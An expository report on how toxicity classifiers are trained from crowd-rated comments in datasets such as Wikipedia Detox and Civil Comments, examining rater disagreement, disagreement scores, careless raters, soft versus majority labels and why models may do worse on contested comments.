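# Toxicity classifiers trained mostly on comments that raters agree about, and how they handle contested comments

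## How toxicity data are labelled, and the problem with easy comments

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether people would find an online comment abusive. Websites use such programs to hide comments or hold them for a moderator, and researchers use them as measuring instruments. The best known is Perspective API, a service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 research papers that studied or used it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them, and to filter toxic text out of language models' training data in 29. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration, so anyone who relied on Perspective API has to build a replacement or judge someone else's.

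"Toxic" has no agreed definition. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses a common one, in which a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation. This definition depends on a reader's reaction, and readers react differently, so builders of classifiers ask several people to rate each comment. Nearly all the raters agree on many comments, but they split about evenly on some. This report is about those contested comments.

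### From comments to a classifier

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, documented the whole process unusually well. They wanted to detect personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They first drew 37,611 comments at random from a set of 63 million. Only 0.9% of these were attacks, too few to train on, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The combined set had 115,737 comments, 11.7% of them attacks.

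Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower, called raters, then labelled the comments. Each rater had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten raters labelled every comment. Wulczyn and colleagues chose the wording of their question by trying several versions on 1,000 comments and keeping the one that produced the most agreement. This makes sense if disagreement is a sign of a confusing question, but it also tilts the dataset toward agreement from the start.

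Researchers then convert the ten votes into a value that a model can learn from, either a vote share or a majority label. The vote share is the proportion of a comment's raters who called it toxic (or an attack, or aggressive, depending on the question). The majority label, also called a hard label, is the label that most raters chose. A comment that seven out of ten raters call toxic has a vote share of 0.7, and one that all ten call toxic has a vote share of 1, but both have the majority label "toxic". Most classifiers train on the majority label, so these two comments count as equally toxic during training.

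Papers can also differ in what they mean by "majority". D'Sa, Illina and Fohr (2019), in *Towards Non-Toxic Landscapes*, used a scale with a neutral middle option and labelled a comment toxic if it had at least three toxic votes and more toxic votes than healthy ones. Under that rule, a comment with three toxic votes, two healthy and five neutral is toxic, although seven of the ten raters did not vote toxic. Choosing a different reasonable rule can change the label of a contested comment, but not of a clear one.

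The builder then divides the comments into three parts. Wulczyn and colleagues used three fifths for training, one fifth for development (choosing settings) and one fifth for testing. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the average gap between its output and the labels. The test comments are called held-out because they aren't used in training, and papers report the model's score on them.

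Accuracy, the share of comments the model gets right, is a poor score when toxic comments are rare. Suppose there are 100 held-out comments, 10 of them toxic by majority label, and the model's answers come out like this:

| | Model says toxic | Model says not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label toxic | 6 | 4 |
| Majority label not toxic | 2 | 88 |

Accuracy is 94%, compared with 90% for a model that never flags anything. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is 6 of 8, or 0.75. Recall, the share of toxic comments that the model flags, is 6 of 10, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low whenever either one is low. Here it is 0.67 for the "toxic" class and 0.97 for the "not toxic" class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, here 0.82, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The model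 that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of 0.47.

An early attack classifier by Wulczyn and colleagues reached a precision, recall and F1 of 0.63. Two years later, D'Sa and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.78 with BERT, a language model that they trained further on toxicity labels. The difference doesn't measure progress, because the two label sets differ and contain different shares of toxic comments. None of these scores separates clear comments from contested ones. In the table above, the model makes six errors on 100 comments. If ten of those comments were contested and five of the errors fell on them, the model would be right half the time on contested comments and 99% of the time on the rest, but its accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 would be the same as they are now.

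### Wikipedia Detox and Civil Comments

The comments and votes that Wulczyn and colleagues collected became part of Wikipedia Detox, a public dataset released in 2017. The comments date from 2004 to 2015 and come from the edit history of talk pages, because editors tend to delete attacks from the pages quickly.

Detox holds three sets of labels, and papers that cite "Detox" do not always use the same one. For the attack set, raters said whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment and, if so, whether it was aimed at the recipient, was aimed at a third party, appeared in a quotation, or was of some other kind. The aggression set uses a scale from −3 (very aggressive) to 3 (very friendly). *Controversy and Conformity* (Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues, 2021) counts any negative score on this scale as a vote for "aggressive". The copy used in that paper has about 116,000 comments,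 4,053 raters and 1.37 million votes, or nearly twelve per comment, and 18% of the votes are for "aggressive". The toxicity set is larger, with about 160,000 comments and some ten raters per comment. Its scale runs from "very toxic" through "neither" to "very healthy".

The original release includes every individual vote, so anyone can compute a vote share for any comment. Its page for the toxicity labels, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, also lists some demographic data on the raters. But many people know these comments from the copy that Jigsaw prepared for a public contest on the website Kaggle. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that copy has only a 0 or a 1 for each kind of toxicity, based on the majority vote, so people who use it cannot tell a ten-to-nothing vote from a six-to-four one.

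The Civil Comments dataset is about seventeen times the size of the aggression set. It comes from a commenting plugin for news sites, whose owners released the public comments as an open archive when it shut down in 2017. TensorFlow lists just under two million comments, posted on about 50 English-language sites between 2015 and 2017. Jigsaw paid for the toxicity labels. Borkan and colleagues report that raters chose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and that about 8% of the comments were labelled toxic. The published label is the share of raters who judged the comment toxic, so users who want a majority label must apply a 0.5 threshold themselves.

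The vote shares in Civil Comments vary in quality, though. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that a typical comment had three to ten raters and some had up to thousands, from a pool of almost 9,000. With three raters, a vote share can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so a single dissenter makes a comment as contested as it can be. The raters also judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to, and some of their disagreement may come from guessing at the missing context.

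### A clear comment and a split one

One of the first rows in the copy of *Civil Comments* on the dataset site Hugging Face is a comment thanking someone for tackling "such an urgent design problem". Its vote share is 0, and it is hard to see what any rater could have objected to. D'Sa and colleagues give "You are a big fat idiot, stop spamming my userspace" as an example of a toxic comment from Detox. Almost any method, even a list of insults, will classify both comments correctly.

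Kanclerz and colleagues quote a Detox comment on which the raters split five to five. The commenter calls another editor's behaviour inappropriate and his reaction ludicrous, then asks, "Do they give out admin rights in cornflake packets now?" The comment contains no swearing or threats. Whether it is aggressive depends on how much the reader minds sarcasm, and perhaps on whether the reader thinks the other editor deserved it. A majority label can't record these differences, and a tied vote has no majority. Kanclerz and colleagues counted ties as aggressive.

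Raters usually split over a comment because it is ambiguous, but occasionally the comment is clear and some raters were careless. For *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) had students relabel 1,983 of the Wikipedia comments, most of them with five raters each. The researchers then read through 60 comments that had split three to two in favour of "toxic". In 46 they found something open to interpretation, and in 12 the insult had a target other than a person, as when one editor told another that "your edits are trolling". They judged 7 to be plain insults or incitement, although two of the five raters had not labelled them toxic.

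### The claim

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, were building a system that predicts how much raters will disagree, so they needed a dataset with many votes per comment. They considered Civil Comments and Wikipedia Detox, but rejected Detox because, they wrote, raters largely agreed about most of its comments. A model trained on it might become "overfit" to those comments and then have trouble learning the wording that goes with contested ones, because the dataset contains so few of them.

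Villate-Castillo and colleagues make this point in two sentences explaining their choice of dataset. They ran all their experiments on Civil Comments, so they did not train a model on Detox or compare one with a model trained on a more contested mix of comments. They hedge the claim appropriately with "may" and "can", but citing it as a finding would be misleading.

Their other reason for rejecting Detox was that it does not give the percentage of raters who found a comment toxic. The Kaggle copy does lack this percentage, but it can be calculated from the individual votes in the original release, which Kanclerz and colleagues had already used. The Kaggle copy may well be the source of the confusion.

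Whether Detox is mostly low-disagreement depends on the label set and on how much disagreement counts as low. Wulczyn and colleagues wrote of their attack labels that "most comments do not have a unanimous set of judgments". Pachinger and colleagues relabelled a sample of the Wikipedia comments and found that raters agreed unanimously on most of them, though unanimity is easier to reach with five raters than with ten. A nine-to-one vote is not unanimous but is still low disagreement by most standards.

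If the premise holds, a model will plausibly do worse on contested comments, and there is evidence that this happens. Kanclerz and colleagues found that conventional classifiers, which give every reader the same answer, did worse on Detox the more the raters had disagreed. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy on posts that raters agreed about and 55–58% on disputed ones. But contested comments would be harder for any model, whatever its training data, if only because their majority labels are close to random. The claim of Villate-Castillo and colleagues requires that the shortage of contested comments in training causes a model to do worse on them, and so that a model trained on more of them would do better. We would expect a gap between clear and contested comments whether or not that claim is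 true.

### Two meanings of "overfitting"

The word "overfit" in the claim is easy to misread. In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it memorises its training examples, including coincidences such as a username that happens to appear in three toxic comments. It then scores very well on the training comments and noticeably worse on held-out ones. Kanclerz and colleagues took both standard precautions against this. They used regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's internal numbers small, and early stopping, which ends training once the score on the development comments stops improving.

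Villate-Castillo and colleagues mean something else. Their worry is a model that fits the commonest kind of comment at the expense of a rare kind. It need not have memorised anything. Take 1,000 training comments, 950 clear and 50 contested, and a model that has in effect learned to flag insults and swear words. Say it gets 940 of the clear comments right and 25 of the contested ones, no better than a coin. Its accuracy is 96.5%. If training could teach it enough about sarcasm to get 35 of the contested comments right, accuracy would rise by one percentage point, and fixing the ten remaining errors on clear comments would bring exactly the same gain. Training that minimises the average error has no reason to prefer the harder lesson. (One could just as well say that the model *under*fits the contested comments, and that might have been the better word.)

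Borkan and colleagues note that unconstrained learning systems often pick up the simplest associations that predict the labels. The classifiers of D'Sa and colleagues show some signs of this. One flagged a comment that praised an editor for having the guts "to speak against bullies", while sarcasm and irony led to toxic comments being missed. When D'Sa and colleagues added a single swear word to comments that their models had correctly classified as non-toxic, between 34% and 88% of the classifications changed to toxic, depending on the model and how it represented words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a swear word does make some comments toxic, and the test did not single out contested comments.

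The difference matters to a builder because the usual check for overfitting, which compares training and held-out scores, detects only memorisation. Held-out comments normally come from the same pool as the training comments, so 95% of them are clear cases too. The model in the example would score about 96.5% on both sets, and the check would show no problem. Early stopping would also miss the problem, since the development comments have the same mix. To find neglect of a rare kind of comment, a builder has to score that kind separately, which requires the individual votes.

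## Measuring how much of a dataset is contested

Once a builder has the individual votes, they can measure the skew by dropping the votes of careless raters, giving each comment a disagreement score, and plotting the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments separately. Because toxic comments are rare, a single plot can hide how contested they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic by majority label, and that 60 of those 100 are contested, along with 50 of the other 900. Only 11% of the dataset is contested, but the figure is 60% among the toxic comments, which the classifier is meant to find. Real data can be skewed in this way. In HateXplain, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found that disagreement rates differ between label categories, and that posts labelled offensive are over-represented among the disputed ones.

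### Where to find the votes

The original Detox release has the individual votes for all three label sets. Kanclerz and colleagues used the aggression votes. *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018) used the toxicity votes, which 4,301 raters cast on 159,686 comments. *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language* (Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2024) used the attack votes. The individual votes are in the files titled *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, not in the Kaggle copy.

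For Civil Comments, the published vote share is enough to compute a disagreement score. Judging how reliable that score is, or looking for careless raters, requires the individual votes, which Jigsaw has also released, according to VentureBeat.

### Scoring a comment

Villate-Castillo and colleagues use a distance score,

d = 1 − 2|a − 0.5|,

where a is the vote share. It is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it always equals twice the share of raters in the minority. Kanclerz and colleagues use entropy, a measure from information theory of how unpredictable a randomly chosen rater's vote is:

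H = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a),

with H = 0 when a is 0 or 1. For ten raters the two scores are:

| Vote | Distance score d | Entropy H |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 8–2 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 7–3 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 6–4 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 5–5 | 1 | 1 |

Both scores rank comments in the same order, so the choice between them matters only for cut-offs and averages, where it matters a good deal. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 selects comments with at least three dissenters in ten under the distance score, but at least two in ten under entropy. Villate-Castillo and colleagues chose distance because entropy gives nearly equal values to all the heavily contested comments and is harder to convert back into a percentage of dissenters.

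One dissenter among ten raters gives d = 0.2, so a comment with ten votes can't score between 0 and 0.2. A single dissenter produces a score as low as 0.1 only when there are at least twenty raters. If most comments in a dataset score between 0 and 0.1, the raters were therefore unanimous or nearly unanimous on most comments.

Both formulas also require each vote to be either "toxic" or "not toxic". Many datasets, including Detox, contain ratings on a scale, and reducing these to two options discards how far apart the raters were. Suppose ten raters use a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the builder counts 3 and 4 as toxic. Six raters give comment A a 2 and four give it a 3. Six raters give comment B a 0 and four give it a 4. Both comments have a vote share of 0.4 and d = 0.8, even though A's raters are at most one point apart and B's are split between the two ends of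 the scale.

Several scores measure disagreement among a comment's raters. One is the variance of the ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, add an "Opposition Index", 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle), where low, high and middle are the shares of raters who chose each part of the scale. Pavlopoulos and Likas use nDFU, which is computed from a bar chart of the ratings. It is the largest rise from one bar to the next, moving away from the tallest bar in either direction, divided by the height of the tallest bar. A chart with a single peak has no such rise and scores 0.

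| Score | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance score d | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance | 0.27 | 4.27 |
| Opposition Index | 0 | 0.8 |
| nDFU | 0 | 0.67 |

When raters have only two options, there is no middle option, and the Opposition Index equals the distance score. nDFU is always 0 in this case, so it is useless for a dataset that publishes only vote shares.

The number of label options also affects how often raters disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that raters disagreed on 48.7% of HateXplain's 15,383 training posts. HateXplain has separate labels for hate speech and offensive language, and on 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, raters disagreed only about which of those two labels applied. Merging the two into a single "toxic" label would make all 405 unanimous.

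### How many raters are enough

A vote share estimates the proportion of people who would call a comment toxic, and the estimate is poor when there are few raters. If 30% of people would call a comment toxic, its true distance score is 0.6, so it is fairly contested. Three randomly chosen raters will still be unanimous 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and ten raters about 3% of the time. The same comment can therefore easily look clear in a dataset with three raters per comment and contested in one with ten.

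The share of comments that raters agree on unanimously is hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of raters per comment. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 4,554 messages from Wikipedia talk pages and Civil Comments. About 32 people rated each message for offensiveness on a five-point scale, and they were unanimous on 0.5% of the messages. In a set of tweets, about six people rated each tweet for violence, also on a five-point scale, and they were unanimous on 36%. Violence may well be easier to agree about than offensiveness, but much of the gap must come from the number of raters.

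*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that even within Civil Comments, the number of raters per comment ranges from 3 to 4,936. It pointed out that a comment gets a vote share of 0.33 if one of three raters objects, but only 0.10 if 100 of 1,000 do. The first comment looks more toxic, but that may be chance. If only 10% of people object to a comment, at least one of three raters will still object 27% of the time.

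To compare datasets fairly, a builder can draw the same number of votes at random from every comment or calculate the share of rater pairs that disagree. If k of n raters call a comment toxic, k(n − k) of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs disagree. The expected share doesn't depend on the number of raters. For a comment that 30% of people call toxic, it is 0.42 with either three or thirty raters. This makes averages over many comments comparable, but the score of a single comment with three votes is still unreliable.

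The estimate of disagreement on a single comment can only be improved by adding raters. Villate-Castillo and colleagues, citing Cabitza and colleagues and Aroyo and Welty, recommend at least 12 to 15. They say measured disagreement rarely changes much beyond that number, though they used ten themselves. Even 15 raters give a rough estimate. If opinion is evenly divided, anywhere from 4 to 11 of them could easily vote "toxic".

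Wulczyn and colleagues tested how much adding raters helps. They had 8,000 comments labelled twenty times each, took ten of the votes on each comment as the truth, and checked how well the average of one to ten of the remaining votes predicted it. The rank correlation between the two groups' vote shares, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, was 0.54 with one rater, 0.65 with three, 0.68 with five and 0.71 with ten. They concluded that ten raters were enough. That is fair for labelling a corpus, but a correlation of 0.71 means that two groups of ten people order the comments rather differently, partly because the order among nearly clean comments is mostly due to chance.

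Pachinger and colleagues argue that five raters capture disagreement well enough. Five may be enough to describe a dataset as a whole or to find comments to study by hand. But a builder who wants to sort individual comments into disagreement levels, and then train or test on those levels, should follow the advice to use 12 to 15 raters.

### Careless raters

Removing careless raters can increase the measured disagreement in a dataset. Balayn and colleagues scored the raters of the Detox toxicity set with CrowdTruth, a set of quality measures for crowdsourced labels, and removed the worst ones. The more they removed, the more the remaining raters disagreed with the majority label, until the distribution settled. They attribute this to spammers, most of whom gave every comment the same non-toxic label. Because close to nine in ten Detox comments are non-toxic by majority, a rater who does this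 can agree with the majority nearly all the time without reading anything.

Raters who give every comment the same answer can make some comments look more contested and others less. Suppose that two of a comment's ten raters always answer "not toxic". If three of the eight honest raters object to the comment, the spammers lower its distance score from 0.75 to 0.6. If all eight call it toxic, the spammers raise the score from 0 to 0.4. Spam of this kind makes borderline comments look clearer and plainly toxic ones look contested, which is another reason to plot the two classes separately.

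The usual defence against spammers is gold items, comments whose right answer the builder already knows. Wulczyn and colleagues gave raters an entrance test of ten questions, drawn at random from a pool balanced between attacks and non-attacks, and removed those who scored below 70%. Someone who always answers "not an attack" gets about half of such questions right, but would get nearly 90% if the questions had the same mix as the dataset. Even with the balanced pool, such a rater has about a 17% chance of passing, so Crowdflower also mixed hidden test questions into the work, at a rate of one in ten. These checks excluded roughly the worst 2% of raters. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) describes the toxicity set as made in the same way as the attack set, so the spammers that Balayn and colleagues found had probably got past similar checks.

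Spam may matter less in the aggression set. Kanclerz and colleagues dropped raters who had cast few votes, and also those who had called nothing aggressive in the development comments. This cut the number of raters from 4,053 to 2,450 but removed only 11% of the votes, and the share of votes for "aggressive" slipped from 18.3% to 18.1%. Had the filter mainly removed people who always answered "not aggressive", that share should have gone up. (The test is a crude one, since the filter's purpose was to leave enough votes per person to model individual tastes.)

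A filter can also remove sincere raters. Someone who sincerely objects to sarcasm will often be in the minority, and will get a lower quality score if the score is based on agreement. Balayn and colleagues seem mostly to have avoided this, because removing sincere dissenters would have lowered disagreement, and in their data disagreement rose after filtering. Once they had removed 50 spammers, only 0.09% of raters, or about four people, agreed with the majority every time, so occasional dissent is normal and not a sign of carelessness.

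Repeated items help with the borderline cases. The builder shows a rater the same comment twice, some way apart, and checks whether the answers match. This separates raters who click at random, who will contradict themselves, from those with unusual but settled opinions. Raters who give every comment the same answer also pass this test, so the builder needs gold items as well. The gap between repeats shouldn't be too long. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* that people's beliefs change, so a careful rater may honestly give a different answer later.

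### Why careful raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement into differences between raters, problems with the comment itself, unclear instructions, and randomness. For someone building a classifier, their more useful distinction is between reducible disagreement, which shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise, and irreducible disagreement, which doesn't. Differences in what people find insulting are irreducible, and a classifier ought to reflect them.

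One way to test the distinction would be to show raters the whole conversation for a sample of split comments and count how many splits disappear. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) does not include this experiment, but its data give some idea of what to expect. Three raters judged each Reddit comment after seeing the preceding thread, and for English the raters were experts. Agreement on whether a comment might be toxic was still only 0.35 for English and 0.42 on average over six languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detox, with crowd workers, scored 0.45 on a similar scale. Raters answered different questions in the two datasets, so the numbers don't show that context is useless, but raters evidently still disagree a lot when they have it.

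Schouten and colleagues then went back to their raters and asked why they had disagreed. They did this for 47 English comments on which the raters had already agreed that something toxic was implied, and had answered further questions about who was targeted and what was being said of them. The raters sorted each disagreement into one of five kinds:

- **error**: at least one rater had made a mistake;
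- **orthogonal**: the answers differed but were all correct;
- **conditional**: the disagreement merely followed from an earlier one;
- **subjective**: the raters read the comment differently, but accepted each other's readings as valid;
- **disjunct**: none of the above, usually because a rater rejected another's reading outright.

The raters originally gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Errors alone accounted for 2% to 21%. With errors corrected and orthogonal answers counted as agreement, the raters agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and disjunct cases never exceeded 9%.

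The sample is small, and the analysis leaves out the most important question for a toxicity classifier, which is whether a comment is toxic at all. Pachinger and colleagues' reading of the 60 comments with three-to-two votes bears more directly on that question. Besides the seven plain insults or incitements that two raters had missed, they found four comments that three raters had called toxic but that were definitely not. That makes up to 11 clear mistakes in 60, and another four comments lacked context. Carelessness was therefore a minor cause of split votes in this sample, and a builder who deletes every contested comment as noise will mostly delete honest differences of opinion.

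### Is Detox less contested than Civil Comments?

Villate-Castillo and colleagues report that Detox "primarily contains disagreement scores between 0 and 0.1", while most of their Civil Comments data score between 0.4 and 0.8. For a comment with ten raters, a score in the first range means they all agreed, and a score in the second means two to four of them disagreed with the rest.

The Detox figure is doubtful because computing it requires vote shares, which the same passage says Detox doesn't provide. One guess is that the figure came from the Kaggle copy, where treating the 0-or-1 labels as vote shares would give every comment a distance score of exactly 0. The figure also conflicts with the remark by Wulczyn and colleagues that raters were not unanimous on most comments in the attack set. D'Sa and colleagues found disagreement on "many comments" in the toxicity set and sometimes had trouble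 telling which label was dominant.

Other evidence favours Villate-Castillo and colleagues, at least in a looser form. Balayn and colleagues say that most comments in the toxicity set have high agreement. The mostly unanimous votes that Pachinger and colleagues collected point the same way, even though their sample deliberately included many mildly toxic comments. Pavlopoulos and Likas found an nDFU of 0 for most comments in their sample of the attack set. (They found the same for Civil Comments, and an nDFU of 0 is compatible with a good deal of disagreement, as comment A showed.)

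None of these papers reports the number of Detox comments at each vote split, which would show directly how much of the dataset is contested. Kanclerz and colleagues come closest, with a plot of entropy scores. But the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues report for the attack set allows a rough calculation. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is the share of rater pairs who disagree about a comment, and expected disagreement is what that share would be if the votes were shuffled among all comments. In the aggression set, which covers the same comments, about 18% of votes are for "aggressive". If the share of votes for "attack" is similar, the expected disagreement is 2 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.30, and the observed disagreement is 0.55 times that, or about 0.16.

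In a nine-to-one vote, 20% of rater pairs disagree, and in a five-to-five vote, 56% do. An average of 16% could therefore mean that 81% of comments split nine to one or that 29% split evenly, with the rest unanimous in either case. Because the unanimous share could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%, alpha alone isn't enough to tell whether Wulczyn and colleagues or Villate-Castillo and colleagues are right. It does imply that at most about 35% of comments in the attack set can have three or more dissenters in ten, since 47% of pairs disagree in a seven-to-three vote. Even this calculation isn't possible for the toxicity set, because its creators reported no agreement figure, as *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* notes.

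The Civil Comments figure has a different problem because it comes from an unrepresentative sample. Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only comments with at least ten raters, about 388,000 of two million, which raised the share of toxic comments from 7.93% to 38.52%. If Jigsaw had assigned extra raters at random, the share would have stayed near 8%. Taken at face value, the percentages imply that this fifth of the dataset contains roughly nine tenths of the toxic comments, and that around 1% of the remaining comments are toxic.

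According to VentureBeat, Jigsaw said that some comments got extra raters because of sampling and strategies to improve accuracy. The comments with thousands of raters were probably test questions, which every new rater has to answer. The jump in the toxic share suggests that Jigsaw also sent comments for more ratings when a model or the first few raters had marked them as possibly toxic. Villate-Castillo and colleagues added more ratings from a Jigsaw dataset in which specialised groups of raters had relabelled some of the same comments. Raters usually agree about comments that nobody suspects of being toxic, so these procedures would tend to leave the easy comments with few raters, and the filter then removed them.

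Selection may therefore explain much of the contrast, and possibly all of it. The comments that passed the filter make up only 19% of Civil Comments, and the rest have too few raters for reliable individual scores. Detox is also a selected sample, since two thirds of its attack set comes from users whom Wikipedia had blocked. A fair comparison would take random comments from each dataset, draw the same number of votes for each comment, and compare the share of vote pairs that disagree, separately for toxic and non-toxic comments. The votes needed for this are public. The comments that passed the filter are a good place to find contested comments, but until someone makes this comparison, there is no sound basis for saying that Civil Comments as a whole is more contested than Detox.

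## Why a model trained on clear cases may fail on contested ones

Suppose a builder finds that a classifier does much worse on contested comments than on clear ones. The training set may have had too few contested comments for the model to learn from. The majority labels may have taught it certainty about comments that split the raters. Or the text may not determine which way the majority will go, in which case no classifier could do much better. All three can be true at once, but they predict different results from the two usual remedies:

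| Cause of the low score | If the builder adds contested comments | If the builder trains on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Too few contested examples | Accuracy on contested comments rises | Little changes |
| Majority labels hide doubt | Little changes | Confidence falls towards the vote share, but accuracy may not rise |
| The text does not settle the label | Accuracy can't rise above a ceiling | Accuracy can't rise above the same ceiling |

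### Too few contested examples

Training lowers a model's average loss. The loss on one comment is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the comment's label. It is 0.05 if the model gave the label 95%, 0.6 if it gave 55%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%. If we sort the comments into disagreement levels, the average loss is

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

where each w is a level's share of the comments and each L is the mean loss within that level.

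A model may fail on contested comments because they are too rare in its training data to affect the average loss much. Villate-Castillo and colleagues had this cause in mind when they rejected Detox. If 2% of comments are contested, cutting their mean loss by 0.2 lowers the overall average by only 0.004. If 20% were contested, the same cut would lower it by 0.04, so adding contested comments should help.

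Contested comments can have a large influence on training even if there are few of them, because they can come to supply most of the loss. At the start, the model gives every label a probability of about 50%, so if 10% of the comments are contested, they supply about 10% of the loss. Clear comments are easy to learn, and their loss soon falls. Suppose it has reached 0.05 on the clear 90% of comments and is still 0.6 on the contested 10%. The average loss is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105, and the contested comments supply 0.06 of that, or 57%.

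The model may not learn anything useful from the contested comments in its training data. If two of them look alike to the model but have opposite majority labels, they push its predictions in opposite directions, and their loss stays high. But a large language model can usually tell any two comments apart, if only by a username or an odd spelling, so it can lower the loss by memorising the label of each contested comment, which doesn't help it classify new ones.

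Developers can check how a classifier handles contested comments by comparing its training and held-out accuracy on those comments alone. Low accuracy on both sets suggests that it learned little from them, while much higher accuracy on the training set suggests that it memorised their labels. Adding contested examples to the training data could plausibly fix the first problem. It may also make memorising harder, but it doesn't solve the problem of arbitrary labels.

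A shortage of disputed examples can't be the whole explanation. Nearly half of HateXplain's training posts are disputed, yet *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found a gap of 22 percentage points between agreed and disputed test posts. A shortage could widen the gap in a dataset with fewer disputed posts.

### Majority labels hide doubt

A classifier first computes a score z for each comment, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability of "toxic", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the training target is y, the loss is

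ℓ = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

To see which way training moves z, we need the slope of the loss with respect to z. The slope of ℓ with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dℓ/dz = p − y.

Training moves the score z against the slope of the loss. This raises z when the prediction is below the target and lowers z when the prediction is above it, in proportion to the gap between them.

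If six of ten raters called a comment toxic, its majority label is 1. A prediction of 0.6 then gets an upward push of 0.4, and a prediction of 0.9 gets an upward push of 0.1. The push never reaches zero, because p can approach 1 but not reach it. A comment that all ten raters called toxic gets the same pushes. If the first comment had a soft label of 0.6 instead, a prediction of 0.6 would get no push, and a prediction of 0.9 would get a downward push of 0.3.

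This derivation treats the comment as if the model could adjust its score independently of all the others, but the model uses mostly the same parameters to score similar comments. If 60% of people would call each of 1,000 similar comments toxic, and five raters label each comment, about 680 will get the majority label "toxic". A model that treats the comments as a group will score each one about 0.68, which overstates the 60% but is far from certainty. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) works through the same effect for three raters, where a 90% chance that one rater gives a positive label becomes a 97% chance of a positive majority, and 30% becomes 22%. The distortion grows with the number of raters. To get from 0.68 to nearly 1, the model has to memorise individual comments.

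So the majority vote is only one of two sources of overconfidence on contested comments. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how the two compare in size. They used 9,553 abusive Instagram comments that five raters had graded as mild, moderate or severe, and compared a model's predicted probabilities with the raters' split. They measured the gap with the Brier score, which is based on squared differences, so lower is better. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.294. Even a model that predicted the split of the whole pool of raters exactly could only reach 0.069, because any five raters are a small sample of the pool.

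Bisharat and colleagues then divided the model's output scores by a single constant, chosen to make its confidence match how often it agreed with the majority label. The Brier score fell to 0.182, closing half the gap to the floor. This step uses no vote shares, so that half of the excess error came from confidence that was too high even for predicting the majority label. Using vote shares brought only modest further gains. The gradient argument is correct, but hidden doubt seems to explain less of the overconfidence than the argument alone would suggest.

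Overconfidence doesn't lower accuracy by itself. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.99 both count as "toxic" at a threshold of 0.5, so a change of labels should mainly affect confidence, meaning the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found this pattern. On posts where raters had disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive, average confidence in mistaken predictions was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with a per-rater model, but accuracy on disputed posts didn't improve. Confidence that better matches the model's chance of being right is still useful to a website that uses it to decide which comments a moderator should see.

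### Some comments have no settled answer

If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a fresh panel of five raters will produce a toxic majority with probability

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.68.

The best a classifier can do is to answer "toxic" every time and be right 68% of the time. The words of the comment are the same whoever rates it, and nothing in them reveals which five people will turn up. The ceiling depends on how evenly people are divided and on the size of the panel:

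| People on the larger side | 3 raters | 5 raters | 15 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | over 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |

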